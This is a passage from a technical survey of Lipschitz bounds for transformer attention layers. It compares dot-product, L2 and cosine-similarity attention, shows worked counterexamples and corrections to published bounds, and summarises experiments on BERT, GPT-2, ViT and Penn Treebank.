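| Yudin and colleagues | 6,200 |
| Castin and colleagues, with n + 1 | 5,300 |
| Sum of the three effects, with c = n | 3,200 |

The true constant can be at least 330. Suppose that B multiplies the first two coordinates by 1/8, W_V leaves them unchanged, and all other coordinates of the tokens are zero. Suppose also that 1,023 tokens are at (18, 0) and one is at (21.1, 17.9). Each of the 1,023 tokens gives the lone token about half its attention weight. If the lone token moves slightly along the first axis, each of their outputs moves about 10.3 times as far, so their combined change has a Euclidean norm of 10.3 · √1,023 ≈ 330 times the movement. The same construction works for other values of n and R, so in two or more dimensions growth of order R²√n is unavoidable until n is exponentially large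 in R².

To extend the bound to several heads, Castin and colleagues multiply each head's constant by the norm of its part of the output matrix W_O, then add the results. The stacking rule instead gives ‖W_O‖ times the square root of the sum of the squared constants. For twelve heads, each with constant L, and an orthogonal W_O, the two rules give 12L and about 3.5L respectively.

### Three regimes

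The √n bound describes attention at ordinary sequence lengths. Castin and colleagues also analyze very large R with n fixed, and sequences long enough to treat the tokens as a probability distribution.

**Moderate n.** To show that the growth rate is right, they take W_V as the identity and construct an input where one token attracts nearly all the attention. Suppose B has a negative eigenvalue −γ with unit eigenvector u. Place one token at Ru and the other n − 1 at −Ru. Each token at −Ru gives the lone token a score of γR² and its own group −γR². The Lipschitz constant is then at least

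√(n − 1)/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−2γR²)),

which is at least √(n − 1)/2 as long as n ≤ 1 + exp(2γR²). If B has a positive eigenvalue instead, tokens at Ru and Ru/2 work in the same way, with an eighth of the eigenvalue in place of γ. For real text in pretrained BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues put γR² at roughly 100 to 1,000, so no practical sequence comes near the limit on n.

When all the tokens in a fixed sequence are multiplied by a growing factor R, the softmax weights concentrate. For almost every sequence, each token has its highest score at a single position, and softmax gives that position nearly all the weight when R is very large. The variance under the weights falls exponentially in R², faster than the factor R² grows, so the key and query effects vanish. Only the value effect remains, and the local Lipschitz constant approaches a limit of at most ‖W_V‖√n. The limit is close to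 this bound when a large share of the tokens attend to the same one. Castin and colleagues call this model of attention oversimplified, because in trained networks each token usually spreads its weight over several others.

**Very large n.** With R fixed, the √n bound grows without limit, but the true constant doesn't. Castin and colleagues treat the tokens as a probability distribution and measure changes in the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that the probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For a small change to n equally weighted tokens, this is the Euclidean norm divided by √n. The division affects input and output equally, so the ratio between them is unchanged. Building on calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues, they obtain the bound

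‖W_V‖ · (1 + 3s) · exp(2s),

which does not contain n. They also show that when n is about exp(2γR²), the constant is at least about (γ/2)R² exp(γR²). The upper and lower bounds therefore both have the form R² exp(CR²), with different values of C.

The total attention c leads to a smaller upper bound. Scores lie between −s and s, so no weight exceeds exp(2s)/n and no token receives a total of more than exp(2s). Substituting c = exp(2s) gives

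‖W_V‖ · ((1 + s) exp(s) + s).

This halves the exponent. If B has the eigenvalue −‖B‖, then γR² = s, and for large s the new bound is only about twice the lower one.

Such bounds are useful only when scores are small. The new formula gives 6.4 for every sequence length when s = 1, but the published formula gives 7 × 10⁸⁵ when s = 96. Castin and colleagues point out that dividing attention by this bound to make it 1-Lipschitz would greatly reduce its expressive power on shorter sequences. They consider dividing by the √n bound promising when the length is fixed, as in vision transformers.

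### Causal masking

The proof of the √n theorem also works for attention with a causal mask, where Castin and colleagues state the result with n + 1. The mask can't improve the growth rate, because every later token can still attend to the first one. The result for very large R stays the same.

Order matters with a mask, so the analysis for very long sequences adds a position to each token and compares only tokens at the same position. The published bound is the same as without the mask, (1 + 3s) exp(2s) times ‖W_V‖, but this is slightly too small. If B = 0, masked attention with W_V = I outputs running averages. For two tokens, it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, (x₁ + x₂)/2). This map has Lipschitz constant 1.14, while the formula gives 1. As the number of tokens n grows, the constant of the running average approaches 2. Hardy's inequality, a classical result about running averages, gives this limit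 and also implies that twice the published formula is a valid bound for every s.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues estimated the spectral norm of attention layers' Jacobians on real text. They used a pretrained BERT, a version of it with a causal mask, and GPT-2 with random and with pretrained weights. Each model has twelve attention layers of twelve heads, and tokens with 768 entries. The text came from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news stories. For every even length from 2 to 100, they cut ten separate sequences, ran the model on each, and estimated the norm at the tokens entering a chosen attention layer. At 100 tokens the Jacobian has 76,800 rows, so they used power iteration instead of writing out the full matrix.

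In both versions of BERT and in the random GPT-2, the local constant grew roughly like n^(1/4). From 2 to 100 tokens, that is growth by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 7 for √n. This range is short for estimating an exponent, and the experiment provides little evidence about sequences of many thousands of tokens.

They also built inputs meant to make the local Lipschitz constant large. Gradient ascent on the constant worked poorly, so they used the eigenvector construction, with one token at Ru and the rest at −Ru or Ru/2. The constant then grew like √n. For the two BERT models, R was 15.5 and 21.5, close to the average token length on real text. The randomly initialized GPT-2 needed R = 100, although its tokens on real text have length 27.7, and smaller values of R gave slower growth. This is probably because random query and key matrices produce small scores, so a single token can't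 receive most of the attention unless the tokens are long.

In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, growth on real text could be faster than √n. Castin and colleagues trace this to the model's learned position vectors, which make the typical token norm depend on sequence length. The theorem still holds, because it describes growth in n at a fixed R.

### Normalization in front of attention

In a transformer, the normalization layer before attention supplies R. For any input, LayerNorm outputs tokens of length at most max |γᵢ| · √D + |β|, where D is the number of entries in each token and γ and β are now the layer's learned scale and shift. RMSNorm has the same bound without the |β| term. For D = 768, γ = 1 and β = 0, this gives R = 27.7.

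For RMSNorm without epsilon, Castin and colleagues move the scales into the attention weights. RMSNorm and attention together then project each token onto the unit sphere and apply attention with R = 1, with W_V replaced by √D · W_V diag(γ) and B replaced by D · diag(γ) B diag(γ). This can tighten the bound in the same way as folding batch normalization into a convolution.

The result bounds only the attention that follows the projection, although it is presented as a simple way to bound the two together. Near zero, neither the projection nor the combination has a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, an input of n copies of the earlier token tz and an input of n copies of −tz converge as t shrinks to zero, but their attention outputs stay a fixed distance apart unless W_V maps the normalized token to zero.

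When ε is positive, the composition rule gives the pair a finite global bound, which is max |γᵢ|/√ε times the bound for attention on the ball. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and the earlier example with 1,024 tokens, this is 316 · 3,200, or about a million. If every token entering LayerNorm has variance at least 1, LayerNorm's factor is at most 1 and the bound falls to 3,200.

The worst cases of LayerNorm and attention can coincide. With β = 0, LayerNorm is steepest at tokens it maps to zero, where attention can also be very steep. For example, suppose LayerNorm maps three tokens to 0, Ru and −Ru, with R close to 27.7, while B multiplies u by 1/8 and W_V leaves u unchanged. Attention's slope at the zero token is then 1/3 + (2R²/3)/8 ≈ 64, and LayerNorm multiplies this slope by 316. The Lipschitz constant of the two layers together is therefore at least about 20,000, compared with 83,000 for the product of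 their separate bounds for three tokens.

### Measuring by the largest token

The factor √n comes from adding up changes over all the outputs. If we measure the input and output by their largest token instead, it disappears. When no token moves by more than δ, the value effect is at most δ and the key and query effects are each at most sδ. Attention therefore has a constant of at most

‖W_V‖ · (1 + 2s)

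in the largest-token norm, for any number of tokens. In the running example this is 193.

Which bound is better depends on which input changes matter. If all 1,024 tokens move by up to δ, the largest-token bound limits the movement of each output to 193δ. The same input change has Euclidean size up to 32δ, so the Euclidean bound of 3,200 allows a total output change of about 102,000δ, and under that bound alone, one output could account for all of it. If only one token moves, the Euclidean bound limits the total output change to 3,200δ, about half of the 193 · 32 · δ that follows from the largest-token bound.

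The value of s also depends on how the layer scales its scores. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, divide the inner product of a query and a key by d instead of √d. They measure a vector by its root mean square, which is its length divided by √d, and a sequence by its largest token. If all queries, keys and values have size at most 1, they prove that the output changes by at most

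‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖,

where Δq, Δk and Δv are the changes in the queries, keys and values. The bound holds for any number of tokens, with or without a mask. In this sense attention is 1-Lipschitz on unit-size inputs.

Self-attention computes its queries, keys and values from the same tokens, so a change to the tokens can affect the output through all three. If the weight matrices don't increase the root mean square of their inputs, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the tokens is at most 3. Large and colleagues multiply the output by 1/3 to reduce this bound to 1.

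With the usual division by √d, any bound of this kind must depend on d. Suppose there are two tokens, one whose key and value are both √d · u and one whose key and value are both −√d · u, where u is a unit vector. Moving the query a small distance from zero along u then moves the output about √d times as far, which is 8 times as far for d = 64.

The smaller scores limit how concentrated attention can be. On unit-size inputs they lie between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another. Among 1,024 tokens, none can receive more than about 0.7% of a token's attention. For a token to give half its attention to one of them, its scores must span at least ln 1,023 ≈ 6.9, which requires s ≥ 3.5. With ‖W_V‖ = 1, the largest-token bound is then about 8 and grows only logarithmically with n, so attention can be concentrated while the bound in this norm stays moderate.

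*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), by Newhouse and colleagues, extends the result to inputs of other sizes. If ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest sizes of the queries, keys and values, the constant in front of the sum becomes

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)).

The same proof gives the formula. A change in the queries affects the output by at most ‖k‖‖v‖ times its size, and a change in the keys affects it by at most ‖q‖‖v‖ times its size.

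### Bounds that depend on the attention weights

A bound for the whole ball has to allow for the worst arrangement of tokens. At a known input, we can use the tokens and weights that actually occur. Castin and colleagues give a version in which r, the largest distance between two tokens, and a number ρ replace R and ‖B‖. Their ρ limits only |Bᵀxᵢ|, which is not enough. Suppose B maps the first axis to the second and sends everything else to zero, and take the tokens (R, 0) and (−R, 0). Then Bᵀxᵢ = 0 for both, and with W_V = I their formula gives √6 for every R. But moving one token along the second axis changes its output R² times as fast. The result holds if ρ also limits |Bxᵢ|, and adding the three effects directly gives

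‖W_V‖ · (√c + (√c + 1)ρr).

For n identical tokens without a mask, r = 0 and c = 1, so the bound is exactly ‖W_V‖.

Yudin and colleagues use the attention weights in more detail. Let P be the n × n matrix of weights and X the matrix with one token per row. Let M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ be the Jacobian of softmax when its output is p, and let pᵢ be the weights that token i gives. They prove that the Jacobian norm of one head is at most

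‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖B‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(pᵢ)‖),

with spectral norms throughout. The factor ‖M(pᵢ)‖ is never more than 1/2. It is 1/n for uniform weights and approaches zero when one token receives nearly all the weight.

#### A sharper bound for softmax

Yudin and colleagues also bound ‖M(p)‖ by a simple function of the two largest weights, p₁ ≥ p₂:

g₁(p) = p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

Let y be an eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue λ. Its entries sum to zero, and we can choose its sign so that only y₁, the entry for p₁, is positive. The inner product ⟨p, y⟩ is then at least (p₁ − p₂)y₁. The first row of the eigenvalue equation gives λ = p₁(1 − ⟨p, y⟩/y₁), so λ is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

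The bound g₁ is exact when all the weights except the largest are equal. For one weight of 0.9 and ten of 0.01, g₁ and the true norm are both 0.099, while Nair's row-sum bound is 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18. In ViT-L, a large vision transformer, g₁ exceeded the true norm by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the row-sum bound.

#### Comparison with earlier bounds

For uniform attention, ‖P‖ = 1 and ‖X‖² is at most nR², so the bound of Yudin and colleagues is at most ‖W_V‖ · (1 + 2s), with no factor of √n. In the worst case, however, the bound grows in proportion to n. Its softmax factor is a maximum over all tokens, so one token that splits its attention evenly between two others brings that factor close to 1/2. In the running example with tokens of full length, the second term is then between 128 and about 98,000, depending on how widely the tokens' directions are spread. The bound of 3,200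 lies within that range, so neither bound is always tighter.

Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds on ViT-L with 196 tokens and 5,000 ImageNet images, and report that their weight-dependent bound was considerably tighter across heads and layers. But it bounds the slope only at one input, and the attention weights can differ at nearby inputs.

#### The JaSMin regularizer

JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization) uses this formula to reduce sensitivity during training. It adds a penalty to the loss for each head in each layer, equal to the largest value of log g₁(pᵢ) over the tokens. This pushes the largest attention weight to be either small or close to 1. For example, if g₁ is at most 0.09, the largest weight must be either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

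A variant penalizes log(g₁/g_k), where g_k = p_k(1 − p_k + p_{k+1}) and p_k is the k-th largest attention weight. This penalty favours attention spread evenly over at least k tokens. It doesn't work directly with a causal mask, because the first k − 1 tokens have fewer than k tokens to attend to.

Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer, on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over three runs. They compared JaSMin with Specformer, Hu and colleagues' method, which penalizes the spectral norms of the query, key and value matrices. The PGD attack takes repeated gradient steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. The limits apply to the change in each pixel value.

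| Training method | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.1% | 27.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Specformer | 90.1% | 28.1% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| JaSMin, log g₁ | 88.8% | 32.6% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| JaSMin, k = 10 | 91.1% | 30.3% | 15.5% | 2.5% |

Penalizing g₁ raised accuracy under PGD by five to six points and lowered accuracy without an attack by about two points. The variant with k = 10 gained less under PGD but avoided that drop. JaSMin also noticeably reduced the measured Jacobian norm of the network after its patch embedding, while Specformer hardly changed the average norm.

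AutoAttack still succeeded against every version on more than 96% of the images, and none of these accuracies is certified. JaSMin doesn't limit ‖W_V‖, ‖B‖ or the token lengths, so it doesn't fix a Lipschitz bound in advance. Pushing the weights to extremes can also slow learning, because the gradients for W_Q and W_K contain the same softmax factor and shrink with it.

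## L2 attention

The bounds on dot-product attention hold only for tokens of length at most R, and they grow with R². Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention as a replacement. Its weights depend on the distance between a query and a key instead of their inner product, and its Lipschitz constant is finite for tokens of any length.

### Definition

With H heads, each query and key has d = D/H entries. The weight that token i gives to token j is

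Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−|W_Q xᵢ − W_K xⱼ|²/√d),

and each token's weights add up to 1. Expanding the square for a query q and a key k gives

−|q − k|² = 2 q·k − |q|² − |k|².

The term |q|² is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on keys with large norms. It needs the same matrix multiplications as dot-product attention and takes about as long to run. In a five-layer language model, Kim and colleagues measured 108 seconds per pass through the data for L2 attention and 110 for dot-product attention.

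The layer has two further conditions. The query and key matrices of each head must be equal, W_Q = W_K, which is called tying. Each head must also multiply its weighted average by the matrix

A = W_QᵀW_Q/√d

before applying W_V, so its output at position i is W_V A Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ. The output matrix W_O then combines the heads as usual.

For the tokens (0, R, −R) with all projection weights equal to 1, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token grows like R² in dot-product attention, reaching 6,667 at R = 100. In L2 attention, this slope peaks at about 1.65, near R = 1.35, and then falls toward 1. The distant tokens still pull the output in opposite directions, but their attention weights shrink like exp(−R²).

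### Why the query and key matrices must be equal

Suppose tokens are single numbers, each token's query is the token itself, and its key is twice the token. For the tokens (R, 0), the first query is R and the keys are 2R and 0. Both keys are at distance R from the query, so each gets weight 1/2, however large R is. The slope of the first output with respect to the second token is 1/2 − R². At R = 100, moving the second token from 0 to 0.001 lowers the first output from 50 to about 40.

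Kim and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. Let yⱼ = W_Q xᵢ − W_K xⱼ be the difference between token i's query and token j's key. They choose the other tokens so that yⱼ = −yᵢ for every j ≠ i. Every key is then equally far from the query, and all n weights are 1/n. The derivative of output i with respect to another token contains a term proportional to yᵢyᵢᵀ/n². The printed coefficient is too large for n above 2, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Since yᵢ = (W_Q − W_K)xᵢ, it can be arbitrarily long whenever the two matrices differ. Tying the matrices makes each token's key equal its query, so yᵢ is always zero.

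The proof also assumes that W_K has full rank. Some such assumption is necessary, because if W_K = 0, all keys are zero and the layer averages the tokens, and averaging is Lipschitz.

Later accounts sometimes omit the tying condition. Luo and colleagues define the layer with separate matrices W_Q and W_K and give both of its Lipschitz bounds without requiring W_Q = W_K. A layer built from that description generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. Qi and colleagues state the condition. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* also states it, but its score formula contains the difference W_Q X − W_K X, which is zero for every input when the matrices are equal.

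The matrix A is needed to remove the directions that a head's queries ignore, since queries usually have fewer entries than the tokens. In an example where tokens have two entries, the query and key could both be the first entry. For the tokens (0, R) and (1, −R), a small change in the first token's first entry then shifts that token's attention weights at a rate that doesn't depend on R. But without A, the second entry of the weighted average would change about 0.79R times as fast as the first token's first entry.

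This extra multiplication restricts the head to passing on information that it also uses to compare tokens. Kim and colleagues consider the multiplication nearly harmless because W_V can apply any linear map afterwards, but no such map can recover what A has removed.

### Why the tied layer is Lipschitz

Rescale the queries to yⱼ = W_Q xⱼ/d^(1/4). The weights are then proportional to exp(−|yᵢ − yⱼ|²), and the head's output is

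W_V W_Qᵀ/d^(1/4) · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ yⱼ.

The head thus applies a linear map, averages the results, and applies another linear map. The averaging step contains no learned weights, so it remains to bound its Lipschitz constant.

Let mᵢ and Cᵢ again be the average and covariance matrix under token i's weights, now of the vectors yⱼ. If each yⱼ moves by a small εⱼ, then mᵢ changes through the same three effects as in dot-product attention:

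- Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ εⱼ from the values.
- 2Cᵢεᵢ from token i's query.
- −2 Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (yⱼ − mᵢ)((yⱼ − yᵢ)·εⱼ) from the keys.

The variance in the second term caused the trouble in dot-product attention. Here it is at most the average squared distance from token i,

V = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ |yⱼ − yᵢ|².

If no vector moves by more than δ, the first term is at most δ and the second at most 2Vδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the third is also at most 2Vδ. The averaging step therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + 4V in the largest-token norm, where V now stands for the largest value V can take.

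To find that value, write zⱼ for the squared distance |yⱼ − yᵢ|². Then

V = Σ zⱼ exp(−zⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(−zⱼ)),

where both sums run over the tokens other than i. The 1 in the denominator is token i's own contribution, and it is there because the matrices are tied. Without it, all the other tokens could move away together and keep their weights, and V would grow without limit. With it, a very distant token contributes almost nothing.

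At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each zⱼ must be zero, which gives zⱼ = 1 + V. All the other tokens are therefore equally far from token i. Writing c for the maximum and substituting zⱼ = 1 + c gives

c · exp(c + 1) = n − 1.

The left side increases with c, and at c = log n it equals e · n · log n, which is at least n − 1. So c is at most log n. Kim and colleagues state this for n of 3 or more, but the bound holds for every n. For n = 1,000, c is 4.42, while log n is 6.91. In the worst case, the other 999 tokens are at a distance of 2.33 and together receive about 82% of the weight.

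The proof also covers masked attention if every token can attend to itself. In that case, n can be the largest number of tokens that any one token can attend to.

### The two bounds

Kim and colleagues state the result in two norms. In the maximum norm, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute row sum of a matrix, the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer is at most

(4c + 1/√d) · ‖W_O‖∞ · max ‖W_V‖∞ · max (‖W_Q‖∞ ‖W_Qᵀ‖∞),

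with each maximum taken over the heads. This is of order log n. In the Euclidean norm, their proof gives

√(n/d) · (4c + 1) · ‖W_O‖ · √(Σ ‖W_Q‖⁴ ‖W_V‖²),

where the sum runs over the heads. This is of order √n log n. For 1,000 tokens, one-dimensional heads and weight norms of 1, with a single head, the two bounds are about 19 and 590. Neither contains the length of the tokens.

The theorem as printed has ‖W_Q‖² instead of ‖W_Q‖⁴ in the Euclidean formula, which makes the formula false for large weights. For example, with two equal scalar tokens, W_Q = 4 and W_V = W_O = 1, moving both tokens by δ moves both outputs by 16δ. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 16, but the printed formula gives about 12. Luo and colleagues repeat the printed formula. The error makes no difference when ‖W_Q‖ = 1, and the maximum-norm formula is correct.

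### How tight the bounds are

For the maximum norm, Kim and colleagues searched for inputs with a large Jacobian, using one-dimensional tokens, identity weights and sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens. They used 50 random starting points for each length. The largest norms they found grew with log n at nearly the same rate as the bound but stayed below it. They suggested that either the search had stopped at local optima or the bound's factor of 4 was too large.

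An explicit example shows that the factor is right for one-dimensional heads. Put one token at zero, half of the others at √(1 + c) and the other half at −√(1 + c). The absolute values in the first row of the Jacobian then add up to

4c + (1 − c)/(1 + c),

which is less than 2 below the bound of 4c + 1. For 1,001 tokens the two values are 17.1 and 18.7. Any larger gap must come from the search.

Kim and colleagues also cite a bound of order √(D log n) in the 1-norm, by Vuckovic and colleagues. For one-dimensional tokens, this can't bound the same quantity, because in the example above the first output's slope with respect to its own token is more than 2c, which grows like 2 log n.

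The Euclidean bound is much looser. Its factor of √n comes from assuming that one input change can be the worst for every output at once. Kim and colleagues left open whether the factor could be reduced. In their one-dimensional experiments, the largest Euclidean norms seemed to grow only like log n, although the search was less reliable than for the maximum norm. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still gives √n log n.

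Castin and colleagues showed that the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention on bounded inputs can grow like √n when nearly all the attention of the other tokens goes to one token. Attention can't concentrate this way in tied L2 attention, because each token is at distance zero from itself and so never gives any other single token more than half its weight.

For one-dimensional heads, this idea leads to a bound without √n. Divide the line into intervals of length 1. If an interval contains k tokens, each of them has k tokens within distance 1, counting itself, so the denominator of its weights is at least k/e. Together, the k tokens therefore give a token at distance r from the interval at most e · exp(−r²) of attention, however large k is. Adding up the intervals on both sides shows that no token receives a total of more than

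2e(1 + exp(−1) + exp(−4) + …) < 7.6.

The same argument limits Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|², the sum of the squared distances weighted by the attention that token j receives, to 4.5. Putting both limits into the three terms from the proof gives a Euclidean bound of

√7.6 + 2c + 2√(4.5c),

which is of order log n. The table compares the bounds for a single one-dimensional head with unit weights.

| Tokens | Maximum norm | Euclidean, Kim and colleagues | Euclidean, from the interval argument |
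|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 115 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 590 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 2,640 | 26 |

This improvement doesn't carry over to the 64-dimensional heads of a typical transformer. In d dimensions, small cubes replace the intervals, and the number of cubes near a token grows exponentially with d.

If d can be as large as the number of tokens n, a logarithmic bound is impossible. In one counterexample, 2√m vectors share a single point, and m others lie at a squared distance of (log m)/2 from it, in mutually perpendicular directions. Each outer token then gives about half its weight to the central group, so moving the whole group in a further perpendicular direction moves every outer output about half as far. The Euclidean norm of the combined output change is about 0.35 · m^(1/4) times that of the input change. For heads with that many dimensions, the Lipschitz constant therefore grows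 at a rate between n^(1/4) and √n log n.

### Invertible attention

Because L2 attention has a known Lipschitz bound, it can serve as the branch of an invertible residual block. Dividing the layer by the bound makes its Lipschitz constant at most 1, and multiplying the result by a factor below 1 makes it a contraction. Kim and colleagues call the divided layer contractive L2 attention. They divide by the maximum-norm bound because it is smaller than the Euclidean one.

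The division weakens the layer considerably. For 288 tokens and heads with 64 dimensions, the bound is about 14 even if every weight norm in the formula is 1. Most inputs are far from the worst case, so the attention branch usually changes its input far less than a contraction could.

*Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz Constrained Self-Attention* (Mukherjee, Patro and Namboodiri, 2021) added L2 attention to three kinds of invertible image model. These models assign a probability density to each image. The usual score is the number of bits needed per pixel value, where lower is better.

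| Model | Data | Without attention | With L2 attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible ResNet | MNIST | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| Invertible ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.45 | 3.40 |
| Residual Flow | MNIST | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Residual Flow | CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 3.34 |
| Residual Flow | ImageNet, 32×32 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| Residual Flow | ImageNet, 64×64 | 3.76 | 3.70 |
| Invertible DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| Invertible DenseNet | ImageNet, 32×32 | 3.98 | 3.75 |

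Attention improved seven of the eight results, and training converged in fewer steps. But the published method doesn't guarantee a contraction. Mukherjee and colleagues divide by a version of the Euclidean bound in which ‖W_Q‖ appears only to the first power, so the divisor is too small when ‖W_Q‖ is large. Their version also divides by √D where the theorem divides by √(D/H), which makes it smaller still with several heads. They then multiply the result by a learned number that starts at 0 and has no stated upper limit. The scores depend on a series for the log-determinant that is only guaranteed to converge for a contraction. Checking the trained layers' actual Lipschitz constants would make the scores more convincing.

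Zha, Zhong and colleagues (*Invertible Attention*, 2021) also obtained an invertible layer by constraining attention's Lipschitz constant. They confirmed that it could reconstruct images from three datasets and reported that it performed similarly to ordinary attention on tasks that need a prediction for every pixel.

### Language modelling on Penn Treebank

To test how much each change reduces accuracy, Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The sentences had up to 288 characters, and the models used eight heads and 512 entries per token. They first tuned the learning-rate schedule for each model and changed one thing at a time.

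Replacing inner products with distances, without tying W_Q and W_K, left the test loss almost unchanged. Tying the two matrices raised the loss slightly. Dividing by the Lipschitz bound raised it noticeably at the same depth, but adding layers removed most of that increase.

Tying also removes parameters, but doubling the number of entries in each query to restore the original count didn't help. This suggests that tying itself limits what the layer can do. One likely reason is that a token can never put more than half its attention weight on any one other token, so a tied head can't, for example, copy information from the preceding character alone.

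A second experiment used a fixed learning rate instead of one that rises gradually and then falls. The table gives the best (lowest) test loss reached during training.

| Layers | Dot-product | Tied L2 | Contractive L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
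| 14 | failed | 1.018 | 1.039 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Tied L2 attention is clearly worse than dot-product attention with two layers, but the gap nearly disappears with six. Dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both L2 versions trained with 18, the most that fitted on one GPU. The best results are close: 1.017 for dot-product attention, 1.008 for tied L2 and 1.029 for contractive L2. The contractive model needed 16 layers to reach its best result, while the dot-product model needed 8.

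Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in stability to the Lipschitz constant. To support this, they fed trained one-layer models sequences in which one token was zero and the others were random. The outputs of L2 attention covered about the same range as the inputs, while those of dot-product attention spread much more widely.

However, the initial weights in L2 attention were also more than ten times smaller than those in dot-product attention, and residual branches that start small can stabilize a deep network by themselves. Training a dot-product model with equally small initial weights would show how much of the stability comes from the bounded Lipschitz constant.

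## Other Lipschitz forms of attention

L2 attention replaces the inner product with a distance. Other designs keep the inner product and limit its effect in another way. They must first account for the size of the tokens. The slope of dot-product attention is already unbounded with two tokens, although Luo and colleagues attribute its lack of a Lipschitz constant to unbounded sequence length. The designs differ most in whether their bounds also grow with the number of tokens n.

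### Cosine-similarity attention

In LipsFormer, Qi and colleagues normalize every query, key and value. The query of token i is

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ/√(|W_Q xᵢ|² + ε),

and W_K and W_V give kᵢ and vᵢ in the same way. The output at position i is ν Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(τ qᵢ·kⱼ). The numbers ν and τ can be fixed or learned. No normalized vector is longer than 1, so every score lies between −τ and τ. The LipsFormer models use τ = 12.

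For the layer to be Lipschitz, the values must be normalized as well as the queries and keys. With scalar tokens (0, R, −R), unit weights and ν = 1, the first query changes at rate 1/√ε, so if the values are unnormalized, the slope of the first output is about 2τR/(3√ε) for large R. Nair describes the layer with unnormalized values and states a bound for it, but that version has no finite Lipschitz constant. With normalized values, the slope is at most (1 + 2τ)/(3√ε) for every R.

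For the fully normalized layer, Qi and colleagues prove the Euclidean bound

(2ν/√ε) · (n(n − 1)τ‖W_K‖ + (n − 1)τ‖W_Q‖ + n‖W_V‖).

Nair's constant of 1/2 for softmax roughly halves the first two terms for long sequences, but the bound is still of order n².

That growth comes from the proof, which bounds the effect of each input token separately and adds the results. The three effects used earlier for dot-product attention give a much smaller bound. The normalization step has constant 1/√ε, and the normalized values have a weighted variance of at most 1. If c is again the largest total attention that any token receives, the layer's constant is at most

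(ν/√ε) · (√c · ‖W_V‖ + √c · τ‖W_K‖ + τ‖W_Q‖).

Since c is at most n, this grows no faster than √n. In the largest-token norm, the same formula holds with c replaced by 1. The table uses 1,024 tokens, τ = 12, ν = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and weight norms of 1.

| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 8.0 × 10⁹ |
| Nair | 4.0 × 10⁹ |
| Three effects, Euclidean norm | 135,000 |
| Three effects, largest-token norm | 7,900 |

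The true constant is at least about 3,800 in both norms. Scalar tokens reach this value if two are zero and the rest are split evenly between R and −R, with R large. The factor 1/√ε ≈ 316 accounts for most of this value. Setting ε = 1 would lower the largest-token bound to 25, but queries and keys much shorter than 1 would then produce weak scores.

With ε = 0 the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. For the scalar tokens (t, 1, −1) and τ = 12, the first output jumps from about ν to about −ν as t changes from positive to negative, because the first token's normalized query jumps from 1 to −1. Newhouse and colleagues warn that the official LipsFormer code may set ε to zero when it normalizes queries and keys, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to that code. A finite constant would then require a minimum length for the unnormalized vectors, like the minimum variance for LayerNorm.

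The layer discards the lengths of the values, but this did not noticeably reduce accuracy. In a 100-epoch comparison on ImageNet, LipsFormer reached 81.6% with cosine-similarity attention and 81.3% with L2 attention, while dot-product attention diverged. The divergence is weak evidence about dot-product attention in an ordinary transformer, because LipsFormer's CenterNorm doesn't limit the length of tokens.

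### Dividing the scores

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021) introduce LipschitzNorm in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*. It divides the attention scores by a number computed from the input and leaves the values unchanged. They designed it mainly for graph attention networks (GATs), in which each layer replaces the vector at each node of a graph with a weighted average over the node's neighbours.

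In the simplest version, a learned vector q scores each input. The normalized score of input j is

q·xⱼ / (|q| · maxₖ |xₖ|).

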